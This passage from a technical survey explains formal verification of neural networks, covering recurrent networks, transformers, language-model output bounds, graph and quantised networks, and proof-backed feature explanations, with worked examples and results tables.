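The unit with weight 0.5 illustrates the risk. Suppose it receives only zeros and ones and outputs "high" when its state exceeds 1.5. The last input contributes 1 to the state if it is a one, the input before it 0.5, the next 0.25, and so on. The output is therefore "high" exactly when the last two inputs are 1 and at least one earlier input was 1, however long ago.

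Suppose the learned automaton's answer depends only on the last ten inputs. It disagrees with the network only on sequences that end in eight zeros followed by two ones and contain a 1 before those ten inputs. About one in 1,024 long random sequences fits this description, so a test on 1,000 of them has a 38% chance of missing every disagreement. A model checker could then prove that inputs more than ten steps old never affect the automaton's answer, even though they can affect the network's.

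The guarantee that carries over to the network is statistical. If the network and the automaton agree on 10,000 random sequences, the sampling formula from the second section limits their disagreement rate to 0.05% with 99% confidence. This limit applies only to sequences drawn in the same way, not to much longer ones. Counterexamples are more reliable, because running the network on a counterexample shows whether the network fails too. If the network doesn't fail, the learner can use the disagreement to correct the automaton.

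The benchmarks in two of the three studies were randomly generated automata or the Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple formal languages. These are favourable tests because a small automaton can describe such languages exactly, but there may be no small automaton that imitates a network trained on ordinary text.

### Agents with memory

When a recurrent network controls a vehicle or a robot, the verifier has to account for both the network's memory and the state of the surroundings. Hosseini and colleagues verify such agents against claims written in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to conditions on single moments.

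A single finite run can refute an "always" claim, and an invariant can prove one. An "eventually" claim can be proved by showing that the event happens within, say, 20 steps, but refuting it requires an infinite run in which the event never happens. Verifiers therefore search for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier combination of surroundings and memory before the event has happened, because the system could then repeat the loop forever.

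The method searches for invariants in two ways. It starts from the initial states and adds every reachable state until no new ones appear. It also starts from all conceivable states and removes those the system can't be in after one step, two steps and so on, until the remaining states satisfy the claim.

One test was a cart that has to balance a pole, starting from the centre with the pole upright. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the method proved for each of four angle limits that the pole always stays within the limit, taking at most 12 seconds. It refuted the same claims for a network with a single layer of 16 units in less than three seconds. With a single layer of 32 units, it found an invariant for the strictest limit in 41 seconds but timed out on two looser limits, which the same invariant would also have proved, so success depends heavily on how the search proceeds.

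These proofs apply to a simplified cart, because Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric functions in the equations of motion with piecewise-linear approximations. They also verified groups of two and four agents that move towards landmarks, each with two recurrent layers of 8 units. They verified these groups for at most nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

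### Questions that no algorithm can settle

In principle, a complete verifier can always give an exact answer for a recurrent ReLU network over a fixed number of steps by checking the unrolled network. Hosseini and colleagues proved that this also holds for their agents if the environment is piecewise linear.

Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable: no algorithm can give the correct answer for every network. This is true even for a question as simple as whether a spam filter ever classifies any text as spam. Bollig proves this for recurrent networks with ReLU units in the state and σ at the output, using probabilistic automata. Such an automaton moves between its states at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter it reads. A recurrent network can calculate the probability of each state exactly by storing it in one unit. To apply the probabilities for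 the current letter, the network subtracts 1 from every unit that doesn't belong to that letter. Since no probability exceeds 1, ReLU then sets these units to 0.

No algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic automaton, whether some text brings it to an accepting state with at least a given probability. An algorithm that answered the question for recurrent networks would also answer it for these automata, so no such algorithm exists. Hosseini and colleagues reach the same conclusion for agents, using an older result that recurrent networks can simulate any computer program. Both arguments assume unlimited numerical precision, which real computers don't have.

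If a text that triggers the filter exists, a program that tries all texts in order of length will eventually find it. If a sound verifier could also prove safety whenever no such text exists, running the two side by side would decide every case, which is impossible. Every sound method, including the search for invariants, must therefore fail to verify some safe networks.

LSTMs raise a further difficulty, even for a fixed number of steps, because their gates use the exponential function and multiply uncertain values. Exact claims about them are therefore statements in the theory of real numbers with addition, multiplication and exponentials. The logician Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement in this theory, and the problem is still open. Bollig shows that this problem is equivalent to verifying feed-forward networks against general logical specifications when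 the networks may use ReLU, a logarithmic variant of ReLU, σ and tanh.

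## What transformers, graph networks and finite-precision networks require

An LSTM multiplies uncertain values at its gates. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, does so in every layer for every pair of inputs. It reads a sequence of tokens, which can be words, parts of words or patches of an image, and represents each token by a vector called its embedding. A mechanism called attention updates each token's vector using the others directly, whereas an LSTM carries a state from one token to the next.

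An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. Token j's score for token i is the dot product of q_i and k_j, usually divided by a constant. Softmax turns these scores s_ij into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

a_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_r e^(s_ir) and output_i = Σ_j a_ij·v_j.

If the input is uncertain, both factors of every product in the attention score are also uncertain, as are the sum that softmax divides by and the values that the attention weights multiply.

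### One head with two tokens

Suppose queries and keys are single numbers. The query q lies in [0.9, 1.1], the first token's key k1 in [0.9, 1.1], and the second token's key k2 in [−0.1, 0.1]. Interval arithmetic puts the score q·k1 in [0.81, 1.21] and the score q·k2 in [−0.11, 0.11]. With two tokens, the first token's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first score minus the second. Subtracting the intervals puts d in [0.70, 1.32], so the weight lies in [0.668, 0.789].

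The exact range is [0.673, 0.789]. The difference between the two scores equals q·(k1 − k2), which is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It could reach 0.70 only if q were 0.9 in one score and 1.1 in the other.

A better treatment of softmax can't recover this loss. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) proves what the best possible bound is once a verifier has reduced the scores to separate intervals, and shows how to compute it quickly. The weighted sum is smallest when every score is at one end of its interval. With K tokens there are 2^K such combinations, but the verifier needs to check only K + 1 of them. It sorts the tokens by value, gives the highest possible scores to the tokens with the smallest values and the lowest to the rest, and tries every cut-off between the two groups. If the two tokens have values 1 and 0, the output equals the first token's weight, and the three candidates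 are 0.715, 0.668 and 0.750, so the minimum is again 0.668. A tighter bound needs information that the intervals have lost, such as the fact that both scores share the same q.

The loss grows when the values are uncertain too, because a token's key and value come from the same vector. If each token's value equals its key, bounding weights and values separately gives an output interval of [0.568, 0.889], while the exact range is [0.611, 0.850]. After a single attention head, the output interval is 34% too wide, compared with 4% for the weight.

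### How the losses grow with depth

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier for these networks. It bounds each product of two uncertain values by one plane from below and one from above, and passes the resulting linear formulas from layer to layer. They tested it on classifiers with up to three layers that decide whether a review is positive or negative. One word's embedding could move by a limited distance, and they searched for the largest distance with a proof. For comparison, they tried every other word in the vocabulary in the same place and recorded the distance to the closest one that changed the answer. These are the averages for Yelp reviews, using Euclidean distance:

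| Layers | Closest word that changes the answer | Distance proved with intervals | Distance proved with planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 0.00031 | 0.483 |
| 2 | 1.103 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 |
| 3 | 1.090 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 |

The closest harmful word stays about the same distance away as the networks get deeper, so the deeper networks don't seem more fragile. Most of the decline in the last column therefore probably comes from the verifier underestimating the safe distance, although the true distance could lie anywhere between the two figures. The test used only ten sentences per network. On SST, a second set of reviews, the decline was less steep, from 0.454 to 0.173.

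Deeper transformers are harder to verify because attention spreads uncertainty. In the first layer, only the changed word is uncertain. After one round of attention, every token depends on that word, so the next layer multiplies uncertain queries by uncertain keys for every pair of tokens. As in an LSTM, wider ranges in one layer then cause disproportionately larger errors in the next. There are also many products to handle, about 1.3 million for the attention scores of a 32-token text in TinyBERT, a small four-layer language model.

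Shi and colleagues also left out the step in which transformers normally divide each token's vector by its standard deviation. This avoided another division by an uncertain number and made the bounds tighter, with little loss of accuracy. They considered BERT, a standard pretrained model at the time, too hard to verify tightly. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) replaced the planes with a form of zonotope, the representation that TwoSafe later used for pairs of inputs. Its tool, DeepT, proved distances 28 times as large on average as the best earlier method did.

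### Better planes and larger networks

Two planes fit under a product equally well. If q and k both lie in [0.9, 1.1], then

q·k ≥ 0.9q + 0.9k − 0.81 and q·k ≥ 1.1q + 1.1k − 1.21.

The plane on the left is exact when either factor is at its minimum and off by 0.04 when both are at their maximum. The same is true of the plane on the right with minimum and maximum swapped. Shi and colleagues always used the plane on the left. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) observed that a ReLU can express the larger of the two planes, so the usual ReLU relaxation applies, with its adjustable slope α between 0 and 1. Changing α changes the mix of the two planes, and every mix is a valid bound. Their tool BuFFeT adjusts the slopes for all products by gradient descent until the lower bound on the margin is positive or time runs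 out.

The evaluation of BuFFeT covered 1,400 tasks on ten models with up to six layers, and included TinyBERT. Each task allowed a change to one word's embedding. With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as the 2020 method. With six layers, it proved robustness at distances up to 3.6 times as large, and with TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. But it was slower. For the six-layer model on SST, its search for the largest provable distance took 16 minutes on average, compared with 11 seconds for the 2020 method.

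A faster variant uses a rule to pick one of the two planes for each product and takes hardly longer than the 2020 method. It proved distances up to 1.8 times as large, but the reason is unclear. The rule compares the lowest and highest values of the difference between the planes, and according to the published formulas these are always equally far from zero (−0.04 and 0.04 in the example), so the comparison never favors either plane.

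Liu and colleagues call the 2020 method the state of the art and use it as their baseline. They don't compare BuFFeT with DeepT, so the gain of up to 3.6 times doesn't show that BuFFeT is more precise than DeepT.

Other researchers have concentrated on softmax. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derived tighter bounds and used them to verify more images on small attention networks. Rezazadeh and Davoodi added their exact solution to a standard bound-propagation method and tested it on networks with a single attention layer that read an image as 16 patches. For telling 0 from 1 at ε = 0.03, the share of correctly classified images they could verify rose from 20.3% to 77.8%, but for all ten digits at the same ε, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

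Deployed language models are much larger than any of these networks. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, has 80 layers and 70 billion parameters, and can attend to tens of thousands of tokens. Even if the bounds were tight enough for such a model, a developer would still have to decide what to prove.

### What a specification for text could say

A box around an image contains other images, but there is nothing between two words, so the verifiers above let the embedding vary instead. Most of the vectors in the permitted region correspond to no word. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap. They found that small regions are easy to verify but contain hardly any real sentences other than the original, while larger ones contain more sentences but often can't be verified. A high percentage of verified regions may therefore be very weak evidence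 of how a network handles texts that people write.

A more meaningful requirement is that the answer stay the same when any of the words are replaced by synonyms from a fixed list. A sentence of 20 words with four synonyms each has 5^20 versions, or about 95 trillion, which is too many to test. A verifier can instead enclose each word's synonyms in a region and prove that the answer is constant for every combination of points in these regions. Bonaert and colleagues did this for long sequences, and report that trying the combinations one by one would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. The value of the guarantee depends on the list, since a word that is a synonym in one sentence can change the meaning of another.

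Casadio and colleagues use whole sentences. Their example is a chatbot that has to admit it is not human, as some proposed laws would require. People can ask whether it is human in many ways, such as "Are you a Robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?". The method generates variants of a question, computes their embeddings, and draws a box around them, rotated to fit closely. A verifier then checks that the classifier labels every point in the box as a question about being human. These boxes were easier to verify than regions of fixed radius and contained more unseen variants. Training on the boxes further increased the number of proofs.

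But a box can also enclose a sentence with a different meaning. One language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot. If the embedding of the rephrased sentence lies in the box, a successful proof guarantees that the network will answer it wrongly. The proof starts from the embedding, so it can't reveal mistakes in the program that computes the embedding.

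Researchers use statistical guarantees for models too large to analyse from the inside. *CluCERT* (2025) applies randomized smoothing to word substitutions, with 1,000 altered copies of each text. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works even with ChatGPT-3.5, which outsiders can reach only through its developer's servers. Rezazadeh and Davoodi describe other approaches that certify a filter around the model or monitor its actions during use. None of these is a proof about what the network computes for every permitted input.

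### Proofs about a single prompt

Language models normally sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmless response one time and a harmful one the next. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that the response to a fixed prompt passes a given check, such as containing no leaked email address.

BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses. One run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. Suppose the response begins with "Sorry" with probability 0.6, with "The" with probability 0.3, and with some other token otherwise. BEAVER expands the most likely branch first. If 90% of the responses that begin with "Sorry" end after that word, that complete, harmless response has probability 0.54. If "The" leads to a leaked address in 80% of cases, that violation has probability 0.24. The probability of passing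 is then at least 0.54 and at most 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, whatever the unexplored branches contain. The bounds hold throughout the search, so it can stop at any time.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the response passes with a probability below 90%, and safe otherwise. They combined ordinary benchmark requests with system prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, and verified 300 prompts per task:

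| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. With the same limit on runs of the model, a method that samples complete responses and adds up their probabilities found only 34 risky prompts for Llama-3.3-70B on the toxicity task. In a separate experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer was still certified risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the problem.

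BEAVER handles 70 billion parameters because it never bounds an attention layer. It runs the network on exact inputs, so its result holds for only one prompt, and changing a single word requires a new search. The responses were short, at most 32 tokens for code and toxic text and 16 for email addresses. On these tasks, BEAVER ignored branches with a probability below 0.001. If a model gives two tokens equal probability at each of the first ten steps, every branch has a probability of 1/1,024 and the search ends. The bounds are then still 0 and 1, unless the check can already reject a response from its first ten tokens. The guarantee covers only whether responses pass the check, which may not match whether they are harmful. For toxicity, the check was another neural network, which sometimes misclassifies text.

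*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) takes a similar approach. It treats text generation as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and limits the tokens considered at each step. A model checker can then prove statements, expressed in a logic of probability and time, about the text this restricted process produces.

### Whether a transformer accepts any text at all

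Some requirements concern every possible text, not just variants of one. A developer might want a network to accept a message only if every keyword from a certain list is immediately followed by a suitable value. To refute this, one has to find a message that the network accepts even though it breaks the rule. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied the simplest such question, which is whether a given transformer accepts any text at all.

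They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every transformer if texts can have any length and the arithmetic is exact. The proof uses tiles with rules about which may lie next to each other, arranged in rows of one tile, two tiles, three tiles and so on. With suitable tiles, each row can record a computer's memory after one more step of a program, so a complete tiling records a whole run. A text can list the tiles row by row, and a transformer can check that each tile fits its neighbours.

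To compare tiles in different rows, the transformer needs the position where each row begins. Counting rows and positions from 0, row n begins at position 0 + 1 + … + n, which gives 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. The transformers in the proof receive these sums as part of their positional information. Their attention puts all its weight on the tokens with the highest score, so it can select the right tile however long the text is. Such a transformer accepts some text exactly when a suitable tiling exists, and no algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether one exists.

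The problem stays undecidable with finite precision if the numbers get more precise as the text gets longer. The number of bits only has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length, so a text of a million tokens needs some fixed multiple of 20 bits.

Fixed-width arithmetic, where every number has the same number of bits b, removes this possibility. There are only 2^b different numbers, so the position information must eventually repeat, and attention loses its reach. Suppose a computer rounds to the nearest multiple of 1/256. If softmax spreads attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, each weight is 0.001, which rounds to 0, and all of them vanish. Sälzer and colleagues showed that this limits the network much as a maximum text length would, and that an algorithm then exists:

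| Texts and arithmetic | Is there a text that the transformer accepts? |
|---|---|
| Any length, exact arithmetic | Undecidable |
| Any length, bits growing with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Length up to n, with difficulty measured against n itself | NP-complete |
| Length up to n, with difficulty measured against the number of digits in n | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Any length, fixed-width arithmetic, periodic position information | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
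| Any length, fixed-width arithmetic, any position information | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long. NEXPTIME-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones, such as verifying ReLU networks, which Katz and colleagues showed to be NP-complete. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, while nobody has proved this for NP-complete problems.

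Real language models use fixed-width numbers and accept texts only up to some maximum length, so questions about them are decidable in principle. But decidability alone doesn't make verification practical, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 100,000 tokens accepts about 10^500,000 texts. As with recurrent networks, sound but incomplete verifiers are still possible when the general problem is undecidable, and every transformer verifier described above is of this kind.

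### Graphs that gain and lose edges

A graph network takes a set of nodes connected by edges, such as bank accounts connected by payments or atoms connected by bonds. Each layer combines every node's vector with those of its neighbours, usually by taking their sum, mean or maximum, and applies an ordinary layer to the result. The network may then classify single nodes, for instance as fraudulent accounts, or add up the vectors of all the nodes to classify the whole graph, for instance as a toxic molecule.

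An attacker can alter a node's features slightly, as with pixels, but can also make a payment that adds an edge. An edge is either present or absent, so the specification sets a budget of edge changes instead of an ε. With a budget of two, the answer must stay the same for every way of adding or removing at most two edges. Cora, a standard test graph of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, has 3.7 million pairs of papers, which gives 6.7 trillion ways to change exactly two of them.

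The budget links parts of the graph, just as a shared query links attention scores. Suppose account T has two neighbours, A and B. A is also connected to C, and B to D. C and D start with the value 1 and all other accounts with 0. In each of two layers, every account takes the sum of its neighbours' values, so A and B have the value 1 after the first layer and T has the value 2 after the second. The network reports fraud if T's value exceeds 0.5, and the attacker may delete one edge.

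A can fall to 0 if the attacker deletes its edge to C, and B can fall to 0 if the attacker deletes its edge to D. A verifier that bounds each account separately therefore concludes that T could fall to 0, and the proof fails. But T can only fall to 0 if the attacker deletes both edges. With one deletion, T never falls below 1, so the network is robust.

An exact method gives every possible edge a variable e that is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if not. A neighbour with value h then contributes e·h to the sum, and the budget limits how many of these variables may change. Because e can only be 0 or 1, linear constraints can describe this product exactly, as they describe a ReLU in VHAGaR. The product is easier to handle than those in attention, where both factors vary continuously. A mean is harder to handle than a sum because the number of neighbours to divide by is uncertain.

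Christopher Hojny, Shiqiang Zhang and colleagues followed this approach in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024), using the graph's structure to narrow the ranges the solver must consider. In *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025), Minghao Liu, Chia-Hsuan Lu and Marta Kwiatkowska extended exact verification to networks that aggregate by mean or maximum, and tested it on citation graphs and two fraud datasets. Both methods verify a given graph under limited changes, so the guarantee is still local.

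A claim about all graphs is harder to verify because graphs can have any size. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange proved in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2023) that no algorithm can decide, for every network that classifies whole graphs, whether some graph produces a given kind of output. For networks that classify nodes, the question is decidable if the number of neighbours per node is limited. A node's classification depends only on nodes within as many steps as the network has layers. With two layers and at most three neighbours per node, that is at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 nodes. These can be connected in finitely many ways, and for each of them the graph network turns into an ordinary feed-forward network. The decidability result doesn't cover a bank's payment network if an account may receive payments from any number of others.

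### Networks with few bits

Developers often quantise a network before putting it on a small device, replacing its 32-bit or 64-bit numbers with numbers of perhaps eight bits. A quantised network isn't necessarily easier to verify, even though it has finitely many inputs. An image with 784 eight-bit pixels has about 10^1,888 possible versions, too many to check individually, and rounding destroys the structure that verifiers exploit. Splitting a ReLU into two cases leaves linear constraints, but a rounded unit is a step function with a step for every value it can take, so splitting it in two leaves two step functions with fewer steps.

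A proof for the original network also doesn't carry over automatically. In the first section, the two-input network answered "high" everywhere in the box around (0.65, 0.4) with ε = 0.1, and its output never fell below 1.1. Now suppose that each hidden unit rounds its output to the nearest multiple of some step:

| Step | Outputs of the hidden units at (0.55, 0.5) | y | Behaviour on the whole box |
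|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 and 0.05 | 1.1 | Always "high" |
| 1/16 | 1.0625 and 0.0625 | 1.125 | Always "high" |
| 1/8 | 1 and 0 | 1 | "High" at the centre, "low" at this point |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | Always "low" |

The proof for a step of 1/16 is simple. Each unit changes by at most half a step, so y changes by at most 1/16, which is less than the distance of 0.1 to the threshold. This argument often works for fine rounding, but in a deep network the rounding errors accumulate and the bound becomes too pessimistic. In the last row the network is robust again but gives the opposite answer, so coarser rounding doesn't always make a network less robust.

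Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that verifying quantised networks exactly, against specifications about individual bits, is PSPACE-hard. This confirmed that the added difficulty is not just a weakness of current tools. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the input size, however long it takes, and researchers believe that it includes harder problems than NP does. The theorem describes the worst case and depends on how much the specification language can express.

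As with transformers, limiting graph networks to a few bits makes verification possible where it was impossible before. Sälzer, François Schwarzentruber and Nicolas Troquard proved in 2025 that a general verification problem for quantised graph networks is PSPACE-complete, and therefore decidable. If a quantised network uses only integers, a proof about it can also match the deployed program exactly, unlike the floating-point proofs discussed earlier. This is because integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no number exceeds the permitted range.

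Binarised networks are the extreme case, with weights and unit outputs that are all 1 or −1. A unit then just counts how many of its inputs match their weights. For example, a unit with weights 1, 1 and −1 that outputs 1 whenever x1 + x2 − x3 is positive does so exactly when at least two of these three conditions hold: x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = −1.

A binary decision diagram represents such a rule as a flow chart that reads one input at a time. At each step, the rest of the decision depends only on how many conditions have held so far, so the chart can merge all paths with the same count. For 100 inputs, it needs at most 5,151 boxes, whereas writing out every sequence of inputs would take 2^100 paths.

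Once the diagram exists, a program can count inputs as well as search for them. For the unit with three inputs, start at x1 = x2 = x3 = 1, where two conditions hold and the output is 1. Changing x1 or x2 leaves only one condition true and changes the output, while changing x3 makes a third condition true and leaves the output the same. So two of the three single changes alter the output. *Model checking deep neural networks* includes in its comparison BDD4BNN, a 2021 tool that builds diagrams for whole binarised networks and was tested on MNIST. BDD4BNN can compute the exact share of inputs in a region that change the network's answer, whereas sampling only estimates it.

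The problem becomes hard again in networks with more than one layer. A second-layer unit counts the outputs of first-layer units, so its diagram must incorporate all of theirs. The combined diagram must represent several counts at once, and its size can grow exponentially with the number of units.

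## Explanations that come with a proof

A verifier can prove that the small network outputs "high" everywhere in a box around (0.9, 0.2), but the proof does not identify which of the two inputs the output depends on. Explanation methods try to identify this. An attribution scores how much each input feature mattered, but usually guarantees nothing about the output. A sufficient explanation is a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the same output whatever values the other features take. This is a claim about infinitely many inputs, which a verifier can check.

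### Scores for features

LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation are well-known attribution methods. LIME runs the network on many altered copies of the input, fits a linear formula to the results with more weight on the closest copies, and reports its coefficients as scores. SHAP measures how much the output changes when a feature takes its actual value, averaged over all subsets of the other features. Features outside the subset take values from other inputs or from a fixed baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backwards through the layers to the inputs, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution.

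Even on the two-input network, the scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the network:

| Method at (0.9, 0.2) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, with altered copies where x1 ≥ x2 | 2 | 0 |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 1) | 1.25 | −0.45 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 1.8 | 0 |
| Relevance propagation, positive contributions only | 1.6 | 0.2 |

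All ten scores follow correctly from the definitions. But x2 looks slightly helpful, irrelevant or harmful depending on the row.

A correct score can also point to the wrong feature. Suppose a bank's model grades risk from 0 to 4, based on two yes/no questions. If the answer to question A is yes, the grade is always 3. If it is no, the grade is 4 when B is yes and 0 when B is no. For an applicant who answers yes to both, A alone determines the grade. Yet if all four combinations of answers are equally likely, SHAP gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.5, because its averages include the grades of applicants who answer no to A. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) say in *Verified SHAP* that they do not aim to defend the principles behind SHAP, and they cite five papers that criticise it.

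Other methods look for a sufficient set of features but test it only on samples. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) evaluated two of them, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three datasets. The sets that Anchors chose were sufficient for 25% of the MNIST images, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images. For SIS, the figures were 22%, 6% and 0%. Anchors aims only for a set that keeps the answer the same with high probability, so a set can meet that standard without being sufficient. But a user who assumes that the chosen pixels decide the answer would usually be wrong.

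### Freeing one feature at a time

A sufficient explanation depends on an input x and a region of allowed inputs, which can be the whole input domain or a box of size ε around x. A set S of features is a sufficient explanation if the network gives the same class to every input in the region that agrees with x on S. The set of all features is always sufficient, so researchers look for minimal sets, from which no feature can be removed without losing sufficiency. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses the definition over the whole domain and calls a minimal set an abductive explanation.

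The standard algorithm starts with all features fixed. It frees one feature and asks a verifier whether the answer can now change. If it can, the algorithm fixes the feature again. If it can't, the feature stays free. At (0.9, 0.2), with the whole square as the region, this takes two queries:

1. Free x1 and hold x2 at 0.2. The output can fall to 0.2, which is "low", so x1 has to stay fixed.
2. Free x2 and hold x1 at 0.9. The output is at least 1.8, which is always "high", so x2 can stay free.

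The explanation is therefore x1 alone. Each query is an ordinary specification. The second query, for example, has the precondition x1 = 0.9 with x2 between 0 and 1, and the postcondition y > 1.

One pass is enough because freeing more features can only make the answer easier to change, so a feature that had to stay fixed early on must still be fixed at the end. If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, the algorithm keeps that feature fixed. The resulting explanation is still sufficient but may not be minimal. The verifier therefore only has to be sound to guarantee sufficiency, but must also be complete to guarantee minimality.

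### What could change the answer

*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while the other features stay fixed. At (0.9, 0.2), x1 is both the only contrastive explanation and the only sufficient one.

For example, suppose a network approves a loan if the applicant has a high income, or has both savings and a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, the minimal sufficient explanations are {income} and {savings, guarantor}. Changing the answer requires changing at least one feature in each, so the contrastive explanations are {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}.

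Each sufficient explanation shares at least one feature with each contrastive one. Otherwise, one could change the answer while holding the sufficient features fixed, which contradicts their sufficiency. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the full result, that the minimal sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. Either list therefore determines the other, and a feature appears in some sufficient explanation if and only if it appears in some contrastive one. This gives a strict test of whether a feature is relevant. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) notes that the test is fast for classifiers written out as truth tables, but a table for n yes/no features has 2^n rows.

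The duality also helps to find the smallest explanation. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) describes how to collect the contrastive sets first and then compute the smallest set that shares a feature with each of them. The second step is NP-hard, but modern solvers can often handle it, and this approach is often faster than a direct search.

### One query per feature, in some order

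The algorithm needs one query per feature, so an MNIST image takes 784 queries, each NP-complete in the worst case. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, a single explanation could take 13 hours.

The explanation depends on the order in which features are freed. In the loan example, freeing income first leaves {savings, guarantor}, while freeing savings first leaves {income}. Both are minimal, since no feature can be dropped from either, but {income} is the smallest. For networks in general, finding the smallest explanation can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features.

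The two-input network also has an input with two explanations. At (0.55, 0.6) with ε = 0.1, the output is 1.15. It stays above 1 if either feature varies alone, but can fall to 0.95 if both do. The algorithm discards whichever feature it frees first and returns the other as the explanation.

Programs therefore free the least influential features first, to try to free as many as possible. How they measure influence can greatly change the size of the explanation. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared several orders on a traffic-sign network with only 100 ReLUs. Explanations contained 852 pixels on average with the order used by the tool VeriX, and 287 with an order based on how far each pixel alone could reduce the margin.

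### VeriX and its successors

*VeriX* (2022) applied the one-at-a-time algorithm to image classifiers, with small changes to each pixel instead of arbitrary ones. Its successor, VeriX+, tries to free a batch of pixels with a single query and halves the batch if the query fails. De Palma and colleagues report that such methods can prove minimality only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. For larger networks, the methods can still produce sufficient explanations, but too many queries time out to show that every pixel is needed.

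In 2025, Bassan and colleagues reduced the computation needed for each query by first running it on a smaller network, made by merging units that behave alike. As with the abstract networks proposed for smaller certificates, the smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original, so any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

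The reverse does not hold. If we start from (0.9, 0.2) again, free x2 over its whole range, and replace the unit h2 with its range, [0, 0.9], the smaller network can output 0.9 when x2 = 0, so the proof fails. But the original network outputs 1.8 at (0.9, 0), so the counterexample is false. The method then restores some of the merged units and tries again. It starts with 10% of the units and adds another 10% at each step.

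The table compares this with querying the original network directly. ε was 0.001 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for the others. The sizes are averages at a time limit of 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for traffic signs.

| Network | Weights | Pixels still fixed at the limit: direct / with merging | Time to finish: direct / with merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 million | 409 / 204 of 784 | 208 s / 122 s |
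| CIFAR-10 | 4.2 million | 449 / 308 of 1,024 | 1,838 s / 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs | 0.6 million | 502 / 231 of 1,024 | 23,504 s / 10,235 s |

The explanations are smaller because of the time limit. Given enough time and the same pixel order, both methods reach the same explanation. *FAME* (2026), which also works with approximations of the network, reports smaller explanations and shorter times than VeriX+. It also reports the first explanations of this approximate type for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and estimates how far its explanations are from minimal ones.

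De Palma and colleagues' tool, FaVeX, can reuse case splits from earlier queries because consecutive queries differ by only one pixel or a few. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the previous search's near miss and varies only the newly freed pixels. On the smallest MNIST network, FaVeX took 21 seconds to produce an explanation, compared with 183 for the one-at-a-time method and 65 for batches.

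On large networks, the bigger change was in what counts as an explanation. In the usual method, a pixel whose query times out stays fixed from then on. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, computing explanations for a network with 230,000 ReLUs took over seven hours per CIFAR-10 image. The average explanation contained 731 pixels, and the verifier found no counterexample for any of them, so none was known to matter.

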